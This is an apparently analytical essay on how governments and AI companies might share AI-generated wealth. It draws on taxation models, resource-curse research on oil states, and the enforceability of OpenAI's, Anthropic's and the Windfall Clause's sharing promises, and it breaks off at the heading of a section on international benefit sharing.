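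This tax would raise limited revenue because it exempts businesses' use of AI, which is where AI mostly replaces workers. A general consumption tax would reach more of the gains. The token tax is also a percentage of the price, so it would shrink as AI got cheaper, contrary to Irwin and colleagues' claim that it would bring in the same amount if a model became more efficient. The fall in OpenAI's prices between o3 and GPT-5 would have cut the tax on each input token by seven eighths. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce the tax together.

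Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI companies reinvest nearly everything and their few owners already consume as much as they want. A consumption tax would then raise little, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly. A higher tax gives people more income now but slows growth. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. Suppose AI capital worth 1,000 grows to 1,200 in a year. A 4 percent tax gives people 48 and leaves 1,152 to grow. If people care more about keeping their income steady over time, the best rate is about 11 percent, which gives them 132 and leaves 1,068. After about 14 years, the lower rate would raise more money each year.

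Economists disagree about when governments should start taxing AI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, calculate that the tax should begin when people in office jobs start to consider moving to manual work. Many people would still have wages and political influence at that point. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the law before they lose the incentive to do so, but are open to collecting the tax only once AI profits are very large. A law that takes effect automatically when profits reach a set level would meet both aims, provided later governments did not repeal or weaken it.

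Korinek and Lockwood's calculations assume that the government wants to maximise people's welfare and can make AI companies pay. A tax on AI can replace lost revenue without giving the government a reason to care about people's welfare. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens had political representation, and that handing out some of the money would not change this.

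Spreading ownership might do more. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments invest in AI companies early, or make sure that every citizen owns shares in them. The shares would earn little if AI stalled and a lot if it transformed the economy, which is when tax revenue from wages would fall. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026) also favour shared ownership, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital, because they expect nearly all income eventually to come from computers and robots. If citizens owned the shares themselves, the government would still need to collect taxes from them, which would preserve part of the old tax bargain. But a government can find and seize shares more easily than a merchant's hidden income, so the owners would still depend on courts and elections to protect their property.

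## What oil-rich states show about rulers who do not need their people

Some governments have relied mainly on oil revenue for decades, with little need to tax their citizens' work. They are the closest real parallel to a state funded by AI profits. Since the 1970s, oil money has helped autocrats stay in power, but its effect on living standards has varied enormously. Some rulers spent it on schools and clinics, while others kept it.

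### Oil and democracy

Early research on oil and democracy mostly covered the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian. That made it hard to separate the effect of oil from the effects of the region's history and religion. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) instead compared 113 states around the world between 1971 and 1997. Ross tested how each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, related to the value of its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score.

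A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower on democracy as a result. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits rentier state theory, since farming employs many people and usually earns little rent.

Oil did much more harm to democracy in poor countries than in rich ones. Suppose a country of 20 million people with no oil exports finds a field that produces $10 billion worth a year. Ross estimated that its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

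The study also tested how oil might have this effect. Controlling for the share of government revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, so low taxes may explain part of it. Controlling for military spending reduced it by another 6 percent in a separate test on fewer years, but most of the effect remained unexplained.

These comparisons have a serious weakness, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past, which removes the influence of anything about it that doesn't change. Ross noted that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant in a test of this kind.

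Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. Democracy and resource income rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no resource curse in statistical tests on a larger group of countries.

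Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to reach a different conclusion. They pointed out that oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but much more slowly than other states. A study of oil states alone would miss this difference.

They also argued that the effect of oil had changed. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. The table shows how often countries became democratic before and after this change. In the table, major producers are countries with oil and gas income above $500 per person a year, in 2007 dollars.

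| Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, other countries | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, major oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At these rates, a country without much oil would have a 54 percent chance of moving to democracy at least once during the 22 years of the second period, and a major producer would have a 15 percent chance.

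Andersen and Ross could not prove that nationalisation caused the change, because they lacked reliable data on when each government took control. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one of their models, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Even after 1984, oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in oil producers' scores over time.

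An average can also hide differences between countries, so Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 developing countries one at a time. They compared each with a weighted mix of other countries that had similar democracy scores and economies beforehand. They tested the effect of the peak of oil discoveries, after which a country finds less new oil each year, rather than the effect of the first discovery. They suggest rulers may tighten their control at this point to keep what is left.

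On average, democracy scores ended up 8 percent lower than in the comparison groups. India and Colombia, the only two strong democracies before the peak, showed no significant change. Cameroon and Vietnam remained authoritarian while their comparison groups became more democratic. Sudan was more democratic than its comparison group for a few years after the peak, but later fell far behind it.

But some of the comparisons are weak. Bulgaria, whose communist government fell in 1989 for reasons that had little to do with oil, makes up more than a third of Vietnam's comparison group. Portugal, whose dictatorship fell in 1974, a year before Brazil's peak, makes up 83 percent of Brazil's group. When Masi and Ricciuti left Portugal out, Brazil's apparent loss became a gain. The finding that established democracies are safe also rests on only two countries, although it agrees with what Ross found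 in rich countries.

Ross's review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. It also linked oil to violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions. Ross was a leading participant in the dispute, but Brock Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), which rejected the economic part of the curse, supports the political part. It found that major resource discoveries made countries richer but weakened their democratic institutions.

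### Growth and public services

The claim that resources make countries poorer has held up less well. Early studies found slower growth in countries where resources made up a large share of exports or GDP. But that share also rises when a war or a bad government destroys other industries. According to *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a blog post from NYU's Development Research Institute, Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found that countries with more resources tended to have faster growth and better institutions. They argued that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on resources.

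Brock Smith studied countries that had few known resources until a major discovery after 1950. Income per person rose once extraction began and stayed higher in the long run. Education improved and infant mortality fell. So people can become healthier and better educated under a government that answers to them less.

Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik argued in 2006 that oil's effect on growth depends on a country's institutions. Suppose an entrepreneur can earn 10 by running a factory, or can put the same effort into getting a share of the oil money through friends in government. Pursuing the oil money pays 2 where officials are fairly honest and 8 where they are corrupt. If a boom triples the oil money, those returns rise to 6 and 24. The entrepreneur keeps the factory in the honest country and abandons it in the corrupt one, so the same boom helps the first economy and harms the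 second.

Good institutions could help explain why Botswana and Norway did well, which van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, treats as a central puzzle for the field. Showing that institutions were the cause is harder, because countries with honest officials usually have other advantages too.

Comparing places within one country avoids some of this problem. A 2013 study by Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels looked at Brazilian towns, some of which received large payments from oil production. The money reached the towns' budgets, but public services and living standards improved little. Masi and Ricciuti summarise the explanation as patronage and embezzlement by senior local officials. These towns hold elections, so the right to vote did not ensure that residents benefited. Another study of Brazilian towns found that extra government revenue increased corruption and helped mayors stay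 in office.

Studies that compare countries mostly find that oil goes with worse health and education, but many make a misleading comparison. Suppose oil raises a poor country's income per person from $3,000 to $15,000 within a few years. A study that controls for income compares it with countries that earn $15,000 per person from industry and have been building schools for generations. The oil state looks bad even if its schools are much better than they would have been without oil. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) notes that the few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education. It adds that even these studies estimate an average across countries that treat their people very differently.

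### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 a year in resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, and both were poor autocracies in the early 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Child mortality includes infant deaths, so using the same measure for both countries would not narrow the gap. The president of Equatorial Guinea and a small circle around him control the oil money, and most people live in extreme poverty.

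Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference depends on whether the ruler faced an organised movement that could take over the central government. They trace this in Oman through British diplomatic records. Sultan Said had oil money from the mid-1960s but refused to spend much of it on his people. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because "you educated the people".

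A left-wing rebellion in southern Oman spread towards the rest of the country, and one of the rebels' main complaints was that Oman was still poor despite its oil. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Qaboos and the British believed that development would help prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Some rebels changed sides, and the army had defeated the rest by 1976.

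Qaboos could afford both services and soldiers. Suppose a ruler has an income of 100, spends 30 on the army and still has a 40 percent chance of losing everything to a revolt. The ruler has a 60 percent chance of keeping the remaining 70, for an expected income of 42. Spending another 20 on schools and clinics leaves only 50 but cuts the risk to 10 percent, which raises the expected income to 45. A ruler with an income of only 50 can't do this, because the army and the services would use up all of it. Oil money therefore lets a ruler pay for services, and the threat of revolt is a reason to provide them.

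Eibl and Hertog tested this explanation on global data since 1950. Secondary school enrolment in oil-rich countries that faced such a threat was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in comparable countries without one. Access to health care and schooling also became more equal. Oil-poor countries showed no consistent improvement, and neither did oil-rich countries facing separatists, whom better national services are unlikely to satisfy.

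The sample is small, with only nine oil-rich countries in the test of secondary schooling. The result also held only for left-wing movements, perhaps because they demand redistribution. It did not hold for income from minerals or foreign aid, though these sums were much smaller than oil income. Rulers who paid for clinics also increased repression.

Oman kept its public services long after the rebels had gone. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes are hard to withdraw because cuts give opponents something to organise around. This protects the programmes only if the ruler has reason to fear an opposition.

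### What Norway and Alaska prove

Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when companies found oil off its coast in 1969. The state now taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Governments aim to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 percent of its value a year, so future Norwegians should benefit too.

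Norway's government has taken most of a very large oil rent without becoming less democratic, but Norwegians remained economically important throughout the oil boom. Most of them work, and about 70 percent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway therefore doesn't show that democracy would survive if the government no longer needed its citizens.

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save part of the oil revenue in a permanent fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, more than 80 percent said no. People defend a payment more readily when they all receive it and can see how much they would lose.

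But the dividend was less secure than the fund. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the decision. Full dividends became a major issue in the next election for governor, but the legislature has kept paying less than the original formula would give. Alaska therefore shows that voters can make cutting a payment politically risky, but not that they can guarantee the payment. The dividend is also far too small to live on. Alaskans could defend it because they had votes and courts under a federal constitution that the oil money did not control.

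### How far AI resembles oil

An oil field can earn rents for decades after the main investment, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead. Competition could also leave governments little AI rent to tax, which would weaken the resource curse. Ross found no harm to democracy from farm exports, which earn little rent, but farming employs many people and AI might not. Oil states provide no evidence about an industry with neither rents nor workers, which would leave rulers without a windfall and citizens without bargaining power.

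Oil exporters sell mostly to foreigners, who earn their money elsewhere, so a ruler can neglect the population without losing customers. AI companies sell to businesses and workers at home as well as abroad, so a government that depends on AI revenue has more reason to keep its own economy healthy. This incentive also works against the resource curse, but only while AI companies need those customers. If the owners of AI could use it to make whatever they wanted, they would need customers less than any oil exporter has.

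The leading AI countries also have different starting points. The United States is rich, taxes its people broadly and has long-established elections, and oil has done little visible damage to such democracies. China, its closest competitor, is already authoritarian, so the finding that rents prolong autocracy is more relevant there. The evidence from rich democracies is reassuring about the next few years, when their people will still work and pay taxes. It is weaker evidence about a time when those taxes have disappeared, because no country in these studies experienced such a loss.

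Oil's effect on democracy also depends on who owns the oil income. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy while foreign companies kept most of the oil rent, but strong harm after governments took it over. Private companies now own most of the leading AI systems, so the American government still depends on ordinary taxpayers. This makes a rentier state less likely for now, although it could give the companies a lot of political influence. A government that took most of the profits, perhaps through a public wealth fund, would have more to share but would also need its taxpayers less. Norway managed this with strong institutions already in place, which is a reason to settle who controls such a fund before the sums become large.

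Unlike oil, AI does not eventually run low. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* followed 36 countries and found that 15 years after oil production peaked, their democracy scores were about nine percentage points above the earlier trend, though other changes in those years may account for part of the rise. AI rents could disappear if competitors caught up, but no geological limit would force a government to rely on taxpayers again, so the resource curse could last longer with AI. Masi and Ricciuti's explanation suggests a partial offset, since rulers who don't expect the money to run out have less reason to tighten control over what remains.

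The most worrying difference between oil and AI is that AI could replace officials and soldiers. Oil money can pay them but can't do their work, and they can change sides. Sultan Said of Oman had oil money and spent most of his budget on defence, yet the British advisers and officers he relied on helped his son remove him. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would depend on fewer people who could change sides.

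Automation could also remove the reason Qaboos had for building schools. In the earlier example, the ruler keeps 70 after paying for the army, and services cost 20. If automated police cut the risk of a successful revolt from 40 percent to 5 percent, the ruler's expected income without services is 66.5. With services, it is at most 50, even if there is no risk of revolt. A ruler who cared only about income would stop paying for them. Oman's generosity is poor evidence of how a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would behave. Equatorial Guinea may be the better guide, unless such a ruler cared about the people or voters had secured control beforehand.

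## Whether AI companies' promises to share their wealth can bind them

AI companies have promised to give away part of their wealth, most of which is still hypothetical. If these promises hold, people the companies no longer need could still receive a share. Whether the promises hold depends largely on who controls the money and who can demand it.

### Why an early promise is easy to make and hard to keep

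In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a plan that is best today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem called *time inconsistency*. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses there anyway, the government would rather protect the houses than let them flood. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

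An AI company's promise has the same weakness. Suppose a young company has a 1 in 100 chance of one day earning $1 trillion, and promises to give away a tenth of it. On average the promise costs the company $1 billion. If it wins goodwill from staff and regulators worth $2 billion, the company gains by making it. But if the trillion arrives, keeping the promise costs $100 billion, and the company has already had the goodwill. A company that cares only about money then keeps its word only if

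D ≤ F + R

where D is what it owes, F is what courts and regulators could make it lose by refusing to pay, and R is what it would lose because staff, customers and investors stopped cooperating.

Today R can be large. If AI did most work, R would shrink because the company would need fewer people's cooperation, while the windfall would make D larger. Whether the company kept its promise would then depend mostly on F, or on whether its leaders wanted to keep it. The current leaders may well want to, but other people could be in charge by then.

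A promise is safest when it doesn't depend on the promiser's later choices. This gives four tests:

1. Is the transfer irrevocable, meaning that the money or shares have already left the promiser's control?
2. Can an outsider enforce the promise?
3. If payment depends on some event, such as profits reaching a certain level, can outsiders verify that it has happened?
4. Can the promiser empty the base, meaning the pool of profits or assets from which it has to pay?

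The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can escape a promise without openly breaking it. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. A political dispute in July 2021 led to boycotts, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses, after which the board could no longer impose costs on it. An AI company could similarly move its most profitable work into a business that its promise doesn't cover.

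### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The cap was part of OpenAI's agreements with its investors, and they could renegotiate it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would make it about six times as high after a decade. In October 2025 OpenAI removed it. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance profit against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake.

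The foundation gave up most of the windfall in exchange for a more certain share. Suppose the old cap had limited all investors together to $1 trillion, a made-up figure. The comparison leaves out employees' shares.

| Total value of the business | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | $390 billion |
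| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the stake is worth more to the nonprofit than the cap would have been until the business reaches about $1.35 trillion. Beyond that, the cap would have given it more, and the difference grows without limit. But OpenAI promised the nonprofit more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would restore some of what the nonprofit lost.

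Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition does make a windfall less likely, but a cap that would probably never apply should not have bothered investors much. SoftBank cared enough to reserve the right to halve its planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

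### Who can enforce OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's nonprofit got a large stake partly because outsiders had legal power over the deal. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if directors hand over charitable assets for less than they are worth. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed to satisfy both states. It had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talking with both attorneys general.

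*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor interviewed for the article, considers this better protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill worries that the prospect of profit could sway them. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are partial exceptions. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

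The legal power to remove managers may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, who returned four days later after staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had fired him then left. The board was weaker because the company needed its workers, many of whom held a financial interest in the business and wanted Altman back.

The foundation's stake still meets the tests better than the profit cap did. The foundation already owns its shares, and an attorney general can sue if its directors give them away. The business can dilute the stake by issuing new shares, but it would normally receive money in return. An attempt to move assets out of the foundation's reach would be easier to challenge in court than a decision not to make a voluntary donation.

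### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, many of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a contract in which an AI company would agree early on to give away part of any extremely large profits. The payment would depend on the company's profits as a share of world output, so the company would owe large sums only if it became far more profitable than any company today.

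The proposal's example schedule works like income tax brackets. The table applies it to a company with a yearly profit of $3 trillion, assuming world output of $120 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
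| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The company would give away about $371 billion, or 12 percent of its profit. Shared equally, that is about $45 for each person in the world. A company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing, and one with $150 billion would owe only $300 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that company directors could legally sign such a contract in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually let directors make reasonable donations that they believe will help the company, for example by improving its relations with governments and employees. Because a windfall is unlikely, the clause looks cheap at the time of signing. That helps to justify it legally, but it also makes signing weak evidence that the company would pay.

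One objection is that investors would prefer companies that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that such an unlikely and distant payment should hardly affect a company's value. This reply is weaker for AI companies than for most others. If investors value a company mainly for its small chance of an enormous profit, giving up 12 percent of that profit substantially reduces what the company is worth to them.

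Another objection is that governments could tax the profits instead. A contract could apply before governments agreed on a tax, and it could send money to people in other countries. But a tax authority can inspect a company's accounts and seize its assets, while a charity owed money under the clause would have to sue a company whose profits might exceed most countries' tax revenue.

A company that promises to share its profit can also reduce the profit it has to share. Unless the contract covers subsidiaries and sister companies, the company could record its profits there. Even an honest company may show little profit while it grows, as Anthropic has. In an extreme case, a self-sufficient owner could stop selling AI services and use its machines to make what it wanted for itself, which would leave it enormously rich but with no profit to share.

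No leading AI company has publicly signed the clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest real equivalent, and it lasted six years.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the $83 a share that investors paid when Anthropic went public in November, the pledges were worth $112 billion.

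Anthropic told investors in its October 26 filing that its founders' pledges to give away shares were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and not legally binding (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled when they will give the shares, how many they will give at a time or who will receive them. They also can't sell most of their shares yet, because of restrictions that may last until November 2027, so nobody can say they are late in giving. The pledge fails nearly every test of a binding promise, since no outsider can enforce it and each founder could still sell the shares and keep the money.

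Repeating the pledge in public does make it more embarrassing to break. But the founders are giving up less than it may appear, because they can give away their wealth and keep control. A company that they own together holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua points out that a founder can keep a say in how that company votes while holding only 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had when Anthropic went public. Even after the money was given away, decisions about the technology would stay largely with the people who make them now.

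Anthropic's employees have gone further in one respect, because the company has already acted on their promises. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. During 2026 it issued about 59 million matching shares, worth $4.9 billion at the November offering price. Canelakes notes that many employees can't give away most of their own shares until spring 2027. Some of the money may also sit in *donor-advised funds*, accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities. The funds don't have to pay out in any given year, but a donor can't take back a gift once a fund has it.

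### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a larger commitment on October 18, 2026. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), a new Public Benefit Fund would receive 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI.

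Eight days later, the condition on the initial 5 percent was gone. Canelakes reports that in the filing of October 26, Anthropic described 846.8 million shares as already contributed, equal to 5 percent of its shares at the end of June. They were worth about $74 billion on November 23. But the fund is still a limited liability company that Anthropic owns entirely, so the shares have been set aside for charity in a subsidiary rather than given to a charity.

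Anthropic's final prospectus of November 19 gave exact rules for later contributions, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report. The steps start from the $83 offering price, each 50% above the last, so the first three are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. A step counts only if the share price closes above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days and averages above it over the last ten trading days.

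This share-price trigger is much clearer than a promise to share "excess" profits, because anyone can check share prices. If the board contributed at every step, the fund would own about 15 percent of the company after a tenfold rise in the share price. But reaching a step only permits the board to contribute, so a board that preferred to keep the shares could decline each time without breaking any promise.

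The people who control the fund are also close to the company. As of October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). The final prospectus named four initial managers. Three are founders of Anthropic, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. The fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board decides on payments until it approves rules for running the fund.

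The trust is the most plausible source of outside enforcement. It can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and it could choose people who take the fund seriously. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as a gamble on the trustees' character. Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law only its shareholders can sue it for neglecting its public purpose, not the people who might have received money from the fund.

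Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping the fund flexible, since nobody knows yet who will need help, or whether grants, wages or direct payments would help them most. A charity with rigid rules could spend billions on the wrong problem. But Kydland and Prescott's argument weighs against flexibility, because a company that is free to respond to new needs is also free to do nothing. Anthropic could keep much of the flexibility while limiting its freedom to do nothing. For example, it could give the shares to an independent trust that was free to choose among causes but had to spend a minimum amount each year.

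The table applies the four tests to the main company promises.

| Promise | Irrevocable? | Outside enforcement? | Verifiable trigger? | Can the promiser empty the base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | No | Some, by attorneys general | Yes, with access to the accounts | Yes, by agreeing a higher cap |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Mostly | Yes, by attorneys general | None needed for the 26 percent | Partly, by issuing shares or moving business elsewhere |
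| Windfall Clause | No | Yes, in court | Yes, if auditors can see all profits | Yes, by reporting less profit |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | No | No | No | Yes, by selling the shares and keeping the money |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Not until it pays out | Weak, through the trust and shareholders | Yes, but the board can decline | Partly, by issuing shares or moving business elsewhere |

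The size of these promises matters as well as their strength. The fund's $74 billion would pay every American a basic income of $15,000 a year for about five days. Anthropic says that the fund and its other pledges together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the offering price, enough to fund the same income for three weeks. That is a lot of money for charity, but it could replace many people's wages only if the company became far more valuable.

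### Public stakes in AI companies

Governments can take stakes in AI companies rather than rely on their generosity. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent. The company would donate the shares to a public wealth fund that would pass the returns to citizens, and it had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, 5 percent would be $50 billion, or about $150 for each American.

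President Trump had already shown an interest in such arrangements. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already awarded the company. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Both companies needed something only the government could provide.

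Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the public a 50 percent stake, which would bring in ten times as much as OpenAI's offer. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Owners would resist the larger transfer much harder, and fewer people might invest in new companies if the government took half of every successful one.

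Shares that the government already owns pass the tests better than a founder's pledge. The company can't take them back, and the government can enforce its own claims. The shares also rise in value with the company, so the public doesn't have to guess in advance how large the windfall will be. But a shareholder receives money only when the company pays dividends or the shareholder sells. If the company reinvests everything, a public fund could hold valuable shares for many years and receive no money from them without selling any.

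Public ownership would give citizens a claim on AI's profits, but they would have to rely on the government to share what it received. A future government could sell the stake and spend the money on its army. Alaska's dividend survived partly because voters could punish politicians who cut it, and Norway built its oil fund on institutions that already worked. A government with a large stake would also lose money whenever it restricted AI companies or helped their competitors, which could weaken its interest in protecting citizens from those companies.

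### What political pressure has achieved

These promises show that companies still respond to pressure, though to varying degrees. The clearest example is OpenAI's restructuring, because the company gave up part of its plan after negotiating with officials who could have blocked it. OpenAI also made its offer to the Trump administration as political pressure on it was rising, but it may have hoped for favours in return. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its fund while preparing for a record share sale and facing growing public hostility to AI. The timing suggests that public opinion mattered but doesn't prove it.

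The founders' pledge is harder to explain as a response to pressure, because they made it when they set up Anthropic, long before their shares were worth billions. Dario Amodei has since written that the danger is "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A founder who believes that has a reason to share without being forced, though the belief could also come from fear of what angry people might do.

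All of these companies made their promises while they needed engineers, customers, permission to restructure and enormous sums from investors. The cases are good evidence that pressure works on companies with those needs, but they provide almost no evidence of how a company would behave once it became self-sufficient.

Needing investors has also weakened some promises. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that the leading AI companies have different legal structures but all end up putting financial interests first, because training and running AI costs so much. The removal of OpenAI's profit cap fits this argument well. Anthropic's fund fits it less well, since the company warned investors that its public-benefit decisions could reduce earnings per share, and they bought the shares anyway. A self-sufficient company would no longer have to please investors, which would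 make it easier for generous leaders to give money away but would also leave fewer people able to stop selfish ones.

A company that can make everything it needs, without relying on workers or customers, can still have to obey the law. If it can't defend its data centres against the police, a government can tax it or seize its shares. Political pressure could therefore still work on such a company, unless it became powerful enough to defy the state or controlled the AI that the state used to govern.

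## Whether countries' promises to share AI benefits can be believed

Countries' promises to share the benefits of AI are harder to enforce than AI companies' promises. People can sue a company that breaks a contract, but no court can make a powerful country keep its word. Foreigners who lose out when a country breaks its promise also can't vote against its government.

### What governments could share

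*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses three things a government could share.

| What is shared | Examples | Main attraction | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, cloud computing, data, training for engineers | Countries can build AI for their own languages and needs | One resource is worth little without the others, and some could help rivals or criminals |
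| Access to finished AI | Subsidised subscriptions, open-weight models | Countries avoid the cost of development | Users need electricity and internet access, and many kinds of access can be cut off |
| Money | Foreign aid, a global fund, shares in AI companies | Recipients can buy what they need most | Voters and shareholders may object |

The best way to share AI's benefits depends on the purpose. Sharing money makes sense if the main aim is to reduce poverty, and sharing resources makes sense if the aim is for poorer countries to control their own technology, since a country that only has access still depends on its supplier. Leading states mostly want allies, customers and support for their rules on AI, so they have reason to prefer sharing access, which they can grant to friendly countries and later withdraw.

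Some of this sharing might be unnecessary, because markets may solve much of the price problem. At early 2025 prices, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, but prices were falling fast and many good models were free. Other obstacles will last longer. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Training engineers may also not help a country much if they leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

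### Sharing as a duty and sharing as a trade

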